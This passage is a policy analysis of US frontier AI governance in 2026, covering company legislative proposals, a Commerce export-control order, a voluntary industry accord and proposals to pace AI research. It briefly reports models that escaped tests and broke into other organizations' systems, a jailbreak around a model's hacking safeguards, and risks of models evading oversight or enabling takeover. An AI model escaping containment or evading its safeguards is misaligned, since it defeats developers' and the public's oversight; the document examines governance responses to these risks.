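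The agency would have less power if the evaluator approved the model but government scientists with classified information thought it was dangerous. Under an option Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, or had lacked time or access. This restriction would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but would also waste the government expertise that made Anthropic prefer federal law in 2024.

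None of the remedies would stop a training run, and a company would not need permission to train a successor model, though it would under ControlAI's and Aguirre's plans. The agency might be able to restrict a company's internal use of a model, because risk reports have to consider models used internally.

### The disagreement with OpenAI over preemption

Anthropic argues that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Under its proposal, federal law would even then displace state rules only on the functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Courts would resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states, and a company that complied with federal law could still be liable under state law.

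OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, proposes what the company calls "reverse federalism". Congress would base a national law on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, then preempt state laws that address the same frontier risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as child safety and energy.

OpenAI also proposed making CAISI a permanent agency. Once it had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

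Anthropic's proposal is stronger on blocking and gives the states more protection. OpenAI's is stronger on timing because a government agency would examine a model before its public release. OpenAI also wants outside assessors to check how companies use their most capable models internally and to measure progress toward AI that improves itself. Congress could combine the two proposals by requiring OpenAI's test before release and giving the agency the power Anthropic proposes for acting on the result.

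In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) identifies a problem with the order of OpenAI's steps. Congress can preempt state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests and certify the assessors. In the meantime, companies could be free of state rules without a working federal system in place.

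Anthropic's rule reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A rigorous federal law could displace the state laws the day it was enacted, but companies would have another six months to find an evaluator. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was operating.

### The October draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The bill was weaker than the framework in several ways.

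The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

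Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court, making its own detailed case in addition to the evaluator's. The judge would not defer to either, and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the imagined virus case, the government would still have to go to court after the evaluator's finding, and it might lose.

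Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. A year earlier, Anthropic had wanted SB 53 to give regulators the power to update the rules. The bill would also preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then make the rules stricter. By the standard Anthropic set in June, the bill probably wasn't strong enough to justify preemption.

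Hashim credits the bill with good security provisions and with covering containment failures and automated AI research better than the rival FRONTIER Act did. But he thinks it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

| | Anthropic's June framework | OpenAI's June blueprint | Anthropic's October draft |
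|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Regular reviews by an independent evaluator | CAISI test before release, yearly audits and periodic technical assessments | Periodic reviews by evaluators who certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | Yes, on listed grounds, with or without a lawsuit first | None | Only through a federal court, for an imminent risk |
| State frontier laws | Stay unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Preempted once the federal framework is in place | Preempted |

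### Objections to the requests

Khan applies Vance's worry about rules that favor large companies to OpenAI's blueprint, in which audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier. OpenAI doesn't specify where the threshold would be or who would pay.

Anthropic's framework is better on this point because it specifies the thresholds. A startup below both financial thresholds would have no obligations, and a company spending $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. The largest companies could still gain from their influence over the tests. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to pressure from the most technically capable company it deals with.

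A shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", yet it would give companies only six months to hire an evaluator. It says governments can set standards, fund new evaluators from a common pool and rate their work. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could assign highly rated ones at random. A legal requirement would also create steady demand for evaluators, which voluntary testing has not created.

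Khan suggests that the government do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. This would probably be faster than building a new industry of private evaluators, and the assessments would probably be more independent. Anthropic accepts that a government agency could eventually replace them, but the plan would then depend even more on the administration taking the job seriously.

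The last objection is that Anthropic is helping to write its own rules. The company had obvious interests at stake in June 2026. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reports that it was preparing to go public. The government had also put it on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hashim thinks the October draft shows a company trying to protect itself from a hostile administration.

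Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary treatment, especially after the government used an export-control order to suspend access to two of the company's models. Limits on political favoritism would also protect its competitors. The June framework would give the government real power over Anthropic's main product, which a purely self-interested company would not request. But the October draft shows how much of a proposal can be lost when the regulated company turns it into legal text. Khan advises policymakers to develop their own capacity to write policy instead of ratifying what companies give them.

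### A speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on November 30 with principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three more: outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

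The speed limit is a waiting period between training a frontier model and using it to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude between runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waiting periods of 14 days would add at most 84 days. The proposed legal version would add between 360 and 540 days, which is much better but still short compared with the 20 years ControlAI wanted.

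Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the direction but thinks the world needs many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks this would probably require an international agreement. His organization, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, whereas MIRI would give China a veto.

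### What each actor can do

Anthropic can adopt most of the June framework voluntarily. It already publishes system cards and a safety policy, and it can give evaluators more access or lengthen its waiting period whenever it wants. But it can't make OpenAI or Google do the same, and it might abandon these practices if they became too costly. Anthropic itself warned, when it endorsed SB 53, that competition could lead companies to reduce their safety and disclosure programs.

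States can enact nearly all the rules on publication, incident reports and independent evaluation. They could also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, add the spending test and scale fines to worldwide revenue. These parts mostly work without federal action, unless Congress preempts the state laws.

A state could try to keep a dangerous model out of its own market, which would partly replace a federal block. A waiting period would be harder for a state to enforce, since a company could move the research elsewhere.

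Only a federal agency with new powers from Congress could block a model nationwide. Mandatory testing with classified information would also require such an agency, because CAISI's tests are voluntary.

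## Federal intervention without a licensing law, April to December 2026

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to create a legal process for blocking dangerous models. Two days later, with no such process in place, the Commerce Department effectively took the company's best public model off the market. It used export-control law, which Congress had not written with AI models in mind. This was the most forceful step in a renewed federal intervention in AI that began in April. By December, that intervention had not produced a licensing law, a reporting duty or a mandatory test.

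### From Mythos to a voluntary test

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. According to Bullock, the administration had until then mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and concentrated on preempting state safety laws. Afterwards, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation and safety, and some considered requiring licences for deployment, in the style of the Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI's chief executive had requested something similar in 2023.

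Hacking was likely to change minds because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and a model that finds flaws in every major operating system is evidence of such a risk.

Trump planned to sign a broad executive order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about regulation.

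He signed a narrower order on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to do two things. The first was to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, which the NSA's director would use to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

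- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- help choose those partners, who would use the model early to secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so officials could see a model well before its public release. The threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on its training FLOP, so better algorithms don't weaken it the way they weaken the compute thresholds in ControlAI's and Aguirre's plans. But the threshold covers only hacking, and nobody can apply it until there is a model to test.

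The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a classified designation lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. A developer can't look up the threshold and can only ask whether a model meets it.

The order's bar on mandatory licensing, in Section 3(c), is narrow. Trump wrote that nothing in that section authorizes a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but he did not forbid agencies to restrict a model under another law. A later clause preserves the authority agencies already had, and Commerce used some of it ten days later.

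### The order that withdrew Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 belonged to the same class as Mythos, but Anthropic offered it to the general public with safeguards against its use for hacking. Amazon researchers then documented a way around the safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

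The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a method that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. No developer can currently stop every jailbreak, so the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

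Anthropic was defending its main product, and the government published little of its evidence. Bullock doesn't try to settle who was right about the danger. He objects that officials were apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise with legally questionable powers, and that Anthropic got no due process. The scope of those powers is a separate legal dispute.

The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Commerce let a limited group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, and customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days without it.

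Federal intervention affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI and Bullock both call the result de facto licensing. The term fits in that companies needed the government's agreement to sell a model, but the procedure was little like licensing, in which applicants know what to submit, what standard to meet and how to appeal.

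The directive also did not address the main concern of the transition plans, the use of AI models for AI research. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the models, but the directive did not stop American staff from using them for that research.

### The Accord and its deadlines

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Trump responded on September 29 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which appears as SpaceX in the December commitments).

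The Accord's name is misleading because it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Trump signed an order the same day making "super intelligence" the federal government's term for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces the order as the start of an era. Trump also wanted Congress to put the term into law. If Congress did, a bill to prohibit superintelligence would need a different word for what it prohibits.

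Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
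2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that problems get fixed.

The first layer covers training, which the state laws barely address, and explicitly mentions alignment, which Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks left out. But each company designs its own controls, and the Accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

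The parties disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" when speaking to reporters, while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

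Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in the chair. It adopted a charter in mid-October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The Accord had no dates, so the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which the White House published on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

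| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

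All five remain voluntary, and the last is only an aim. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, and each company will write its own standards.

Still, all six companies should have auditors about a year before Illinois begins to require them. But the December list does not include the access to documents or the published report that Illinois will require.

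### The Great American AI Act

Meanwhile, members of Congress were trying to write the law that the Fable order lacked. On June 4, two days after Trump's order on voluntary testing, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a version meant for comment before anyone introduces a bill.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to serious incidents. The framework would also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk uses the state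 laws' thresholds of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Over a year that comes to $365 million, or 73% of revenue for the smallest company covered. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The draft would also turn CAISI into something like a regulator, though one that does not license developers. According to Bullock, the draft would move the center out of NIST, authorize $100 million a year for it and let it license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. CAISI would set minimum requirements for audits and rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, and could revoke an auditor's license. Commerce could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a few vague pages.

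Its weakest point is enforcement after a bad audit. CAISI could punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor or for hiding records, but Bullock can't find a clear power to make the company fix safeguards that fail an audit, such as those against bioweapons. CAISI might try to create that power by regulation, but courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Trahan's office told Bullock it might be willing to close this gap.

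Bullock found another gap in the draft, which would protect whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law. A rival bill from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect those who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. The difference would matter in a case like the one in *AI 2027*, where an employee leaks evidence that a model is misaligned. The draft would not protect that employee, because building such a model isn't illegal.

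In exchange, preemption meant that for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

Bullock would accept simply trading those three laws for a federal equivalent, but he expects courts to read the clause more broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same logic, a state law about selling AI could be struck down if companies can obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual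 abuse material.

He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater and the politics easier. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that preempting the states would be a "generational mistake". Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still thinks it would do more harm than good as written. That seems right to me, mainly because Congress finds it so hard to pass AI laws that it might leave the 2026 version in place for years after it stopped being adequate.

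### The FRONTIER Act

A smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on July 23. This stand-alone bill took its provisions on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Separating these provisions from the rest of the 269-page draft gave them a better chance of passing.

The Hugging Face hack that summer soon made the bill look incomplete. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September. The bill was still weak on containment in October, when Hashim judged that even Anthropic's leaked draft handled it better.

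Congress moved too slowly. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Congress elected in November takes office on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and find support among new members.

That left the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In early December lawmakers were considering adding stricter controls on chip exports to it. Such controls could help preserve the American lead that Amodei and the White House both care about, but they would not require American developers to test their models or tell the government what they are training.

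### A blueprint with minimum standards

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed an alternative in 2026. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would decide what counts as adequate. The rules would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Like Anthropic's spending test, ARI's could cover a startup with no revenue.

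Each framework would have to address five risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. It would also have to set the point at which the company stops development or deployment. The regulator could tighten the standards in each review cycle but could never lower the required margin of safety.

Government examiners would check whether each company follows its framework, which is roughly what the Illinois audits will check. They would also judge whether the framework is good enough, a decision ARI would never leave to a private auditor. If private auditors eventually became good enough to help, companies would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. Auditors would have to rotate between clients and could earn only a limited share of their income from any one client. Those rules address the race to the bottom that Bullock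 expects in Illinois.

Companies would also report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research, including the share of computing power used for work AI does on its own. They would have four business days to report a major change. These reports would let the government track the speed-up in AI research that makes the *AI 2027* scenario so dangerous.

In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to halt development, stop using a model internally or withdraw it from the public. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

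Under ARI's procedure, the Fable order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless Commerce had gone to court. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Commerce had only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and would probably have lost. The government could have shown a judge any better evidence it had.

ARI leaves states free to set stricter rules. Complying with a federal requirement would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

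The plan depends heavily on the first regulator. If a skeptical Commerce Department set low standards at the start, the rule against lowering them would do little good. Examining every frontier developer would also require technical staff the government doesn't yet have, though ARI would offer higher pay and special hiring rules to recruit them. Like the other bills and blueprints, the plan needs an act of Congress.

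### Is the federal premise returning?

In June 2026 the federal government used binding power over an American frontier developer. The administration had spent 2025 arguing against safety rules, but in 2026 it withdrew a leading model over a safety flaw, gave the NSA a role in testing, and got six companies to accept outside auditors.

On the other reading, the government now intervenes case by case, without the stable rules the plans needed. ControlAI's regulator would publish its thresholds and judge applications before training, and Aguirre's caps would apply equally to every developer. But in 2026 the threshold was classified, the most important decision came in a letter on a Friday evening, and the commitments with dates were voluntary. Bullock expects more of this if Congress doesn't act, with security agencies making decisions that are "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case".

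Trump's statements support both readings. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he compared the Accord to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

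The two November remarks can be reconciled if "guardrails" means promises from companies and occasional orders from the president. On that interpretation, Trump has accepted that someone must sometimes restrain AI developers but still rejects general rules for it.

I find the second reading more convincing. Officials have shown that they will use power over developers, as the plans required, but not that they will use it predictably or before a model exists. Unpredictable power could make things worse, because a company that fears suddenly losing a product has a reason to keep its best models for internal research, a use no federal order has yet stopped. A frightening enough incident might still persuade this administration to support a law, and the Accord's mention of future laws makes it easy for officials to change position.

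### The four federal tasks in December 2026

The table compares federal arrangements at the end of 2024 with those two years later.

| Task | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing developers | None | None in law; one export-control order and at least one request to delay a release |
| Compute reporting | Required above 10^26 FLOP by executive order | None; developers may tell the NSA about models in development |
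| Independent evaluation | Voluntary tests by the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary tests by CAISI and for the NSA's benchmark; outside auditors promised by December 31 |
| Leading a treaty | A network for sharing safety tests | No treaty effort |

Independent evaluation has improved the most. More agencies take part, they can use classified knowledge of hacking, and a company now knows what may happen if it ignores them. But an outside body still can't force a company to show it a model, and the auditors will answer to the companies that hire them.

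Compute reporting has not returned, even though officials took the risks more seriously by the end of 2026. The NSA can learn that a model is dangerous if the developer submits it. But it has no list of large training runs, so it can't tell which models it hasn't seen. Neither the Accord nor the December commitments would provide such a list.

The treaty has the weakest prospects, because Trump rejected international AI governance in September. The Great American AI Act would have had NIST and the Energy Department form coalitions with allied governments on AI research and technical standards. Even those coalitions would have left out China, whose agreement MIRI's plan needs most.

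## Proposals to slow AI under existing presidential powers, 2026

The Fable 5 order showed that federal officials could take a leading model off the market without a new law. That summer, several groups asked how the government might slow AI research itself, and some thought the government would have to act faster than Congress usually does. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, gave the most detailed answers.

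### Plan A and the open letter

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, on July 9, 2026. Axios counted six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. It is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A works mainly by regulating chips. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, sets out the rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, software on the chips would let either country halt them, so that neither government would have to trust the other.

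Critics called this a surveillance state. Alexander answers that the United States already regulates the makers and sellers of drugs like Xanax in much the same way, with little effect on anyone else. He also notes that hardly anyone objected in January when the Trump administration required chipmakers to run comparable checks on their customers as part of a policy on chip sales to China.

He concedes that after 2030, companies could no longer train new models and release the weights. They would have to publish their research instead, so that companies in several countries could build comparable models. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication rule, which would concentrate power.

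Plan A would require the US government to negotiate with China, inspect the AI industry and control how fast AI improves. Alexander wants Congress to share that control with the president. He doesn't expect any government to adopt the plan before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be hard to miss.

Later in July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories, a total that later passed 1,300, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The employees warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone.

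They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not say what the tools should be. Mowshowitz points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

### Four options for American developers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed on August 5, after less than a week's work. It defines pacing as delaying the arrival of AI above a given level of ability, and offers four tentative options for the federal government.

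The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring developers to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. This would stop frontier training, though companies could stockpile training data for later and find cheaper ways to run models. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap.

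Another option divides each company's computing power by purpose. At least 70% might go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving models. Companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let them use the customer share to improve models.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the share reserved for safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that benefited its competitors. The publication rule might also lead companies to keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

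*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take computing power for safety research from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking it from customers lowers that chance to 51% in Gan's baseline case, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The result depends on assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured well, but it's a reason to consider the share of computing used for safety as well as the length of the delay.

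As an alternative to fixed shares, the government could limit which models may assist AI research. The suggested rule would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next.

The most ambitious option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would keep it below some level, such as 1% a month. Even at 1% a month each, three companies would together reach a 40% chance after about 17 months, since 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40. The AI Futures Project uses 40% in its illustration, as an improvement on 75% at full speed, and contrasts it with aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

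A risk limit rewards a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit set as a fixed share of computing power slows careful and careless companies alike. But a risk limit relies on judgment, so officials could use it to punish a company they disliked. Bias would be easier to spot with a fixed share.

For all four options, the AI Futures Project relies mainly on outside auditors with roughly the same access as employees. They would check where the computing power goes, test internal models, and decide whether a model's activity counts as AI research. For the compute shares, whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough at first.

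The paper says that the government "could already require" companies to pace development "today with essentially no further preparation". This seems to mean that a pause would be simple to carry out, since the paper doesn't identify a law that would authorize one. It mentions the Defense Production Act only in a list of other possibilities, as the president's tool in *AI 2027*. It also says that some measures may need Congress, including an agency that can compel audits. Its authors would all start trials immediately, but they disagree about whether aggressive slowing would be worthwhile yet.

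### An example of the nine-month rule

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on January 1, 2027, and the model makes the developer's research three times faster. Building the successor would take 12 months using older models, or four using the new one.

- Without the rule, the developer uses the new model immediately and finishes the successor on May 1, 2027.
- With the rule, it uses older models until October 1 and gets three-quarters of the work done. The new model then does the last quarter in one month, so the successor is ready on November 1.

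The rule delays the successor by six months rather than nine, because research continues during the wait. If the new model multiplies research speed by *s*, and the work would take at least nine months with older models, the delay is 9 × (1 − 1/*s*) months. The delay would be six weeks for a model that speeds up research by only 20%, and about eight months for one that speeds it up tenfold. The AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up research much, since they would expect the rule to cause little delay.

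The delays also accumulate. The successor in this example couldn't assist research until August 1, 2028, 15 months later than without the rule. By comparison, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the first successor by about nine days, and Amodei's proposed 90-day wait would delay it by 60 days.

The public would usually get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it, the reverse of what happens in *AI 2027*. Delaying internal use would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to shape its successor. However, one reader of the AI Futures Project post worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that regulators would struggle to determine when training ends. A developer that kept updating a two-year-old model could claim it was still the same model.

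### Checking how companies use their computers

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why even the nine-month rule requires close monitoring of computing power. Auditors would have to confirm that no internal machine was running a restricted model, and rule out research done with another company's newer model or on machines they didn't know about. Delaying training runs would be easier, but better algorithms would accumulate during the delay and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

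The AI Futures Project therefore turned to disclosure in November. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log and classify every job on its computers, then publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. Companies would then limit the share of computing used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place.

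Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits like these look fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean agree that determined cheating would defeat their basic method, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points would still matter under a 15% cap, because a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

Companies could start disclosing the figures without federal action. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest adding them to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving them to financial filings, where false statements carry more liability. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three state frontier laws urged developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

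However, a company that lets auditors in voluntarily can shut them out when their findings become inconvenient. Readers of the AI Futures Project post contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter. The government could give AI auditors a similar right only if a law authorized it.

### What the DPA and IEEPA allow

One reader of the same post replied to the claim about acting today with "There is no law that lets anyone do this." The reader thought courts would reject the two most likely legal grounds, the DPA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

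In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) then examined the Act. It lets the president collect information, a power Biden used for compute reporting. It also lets him put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary to promote the national defense.

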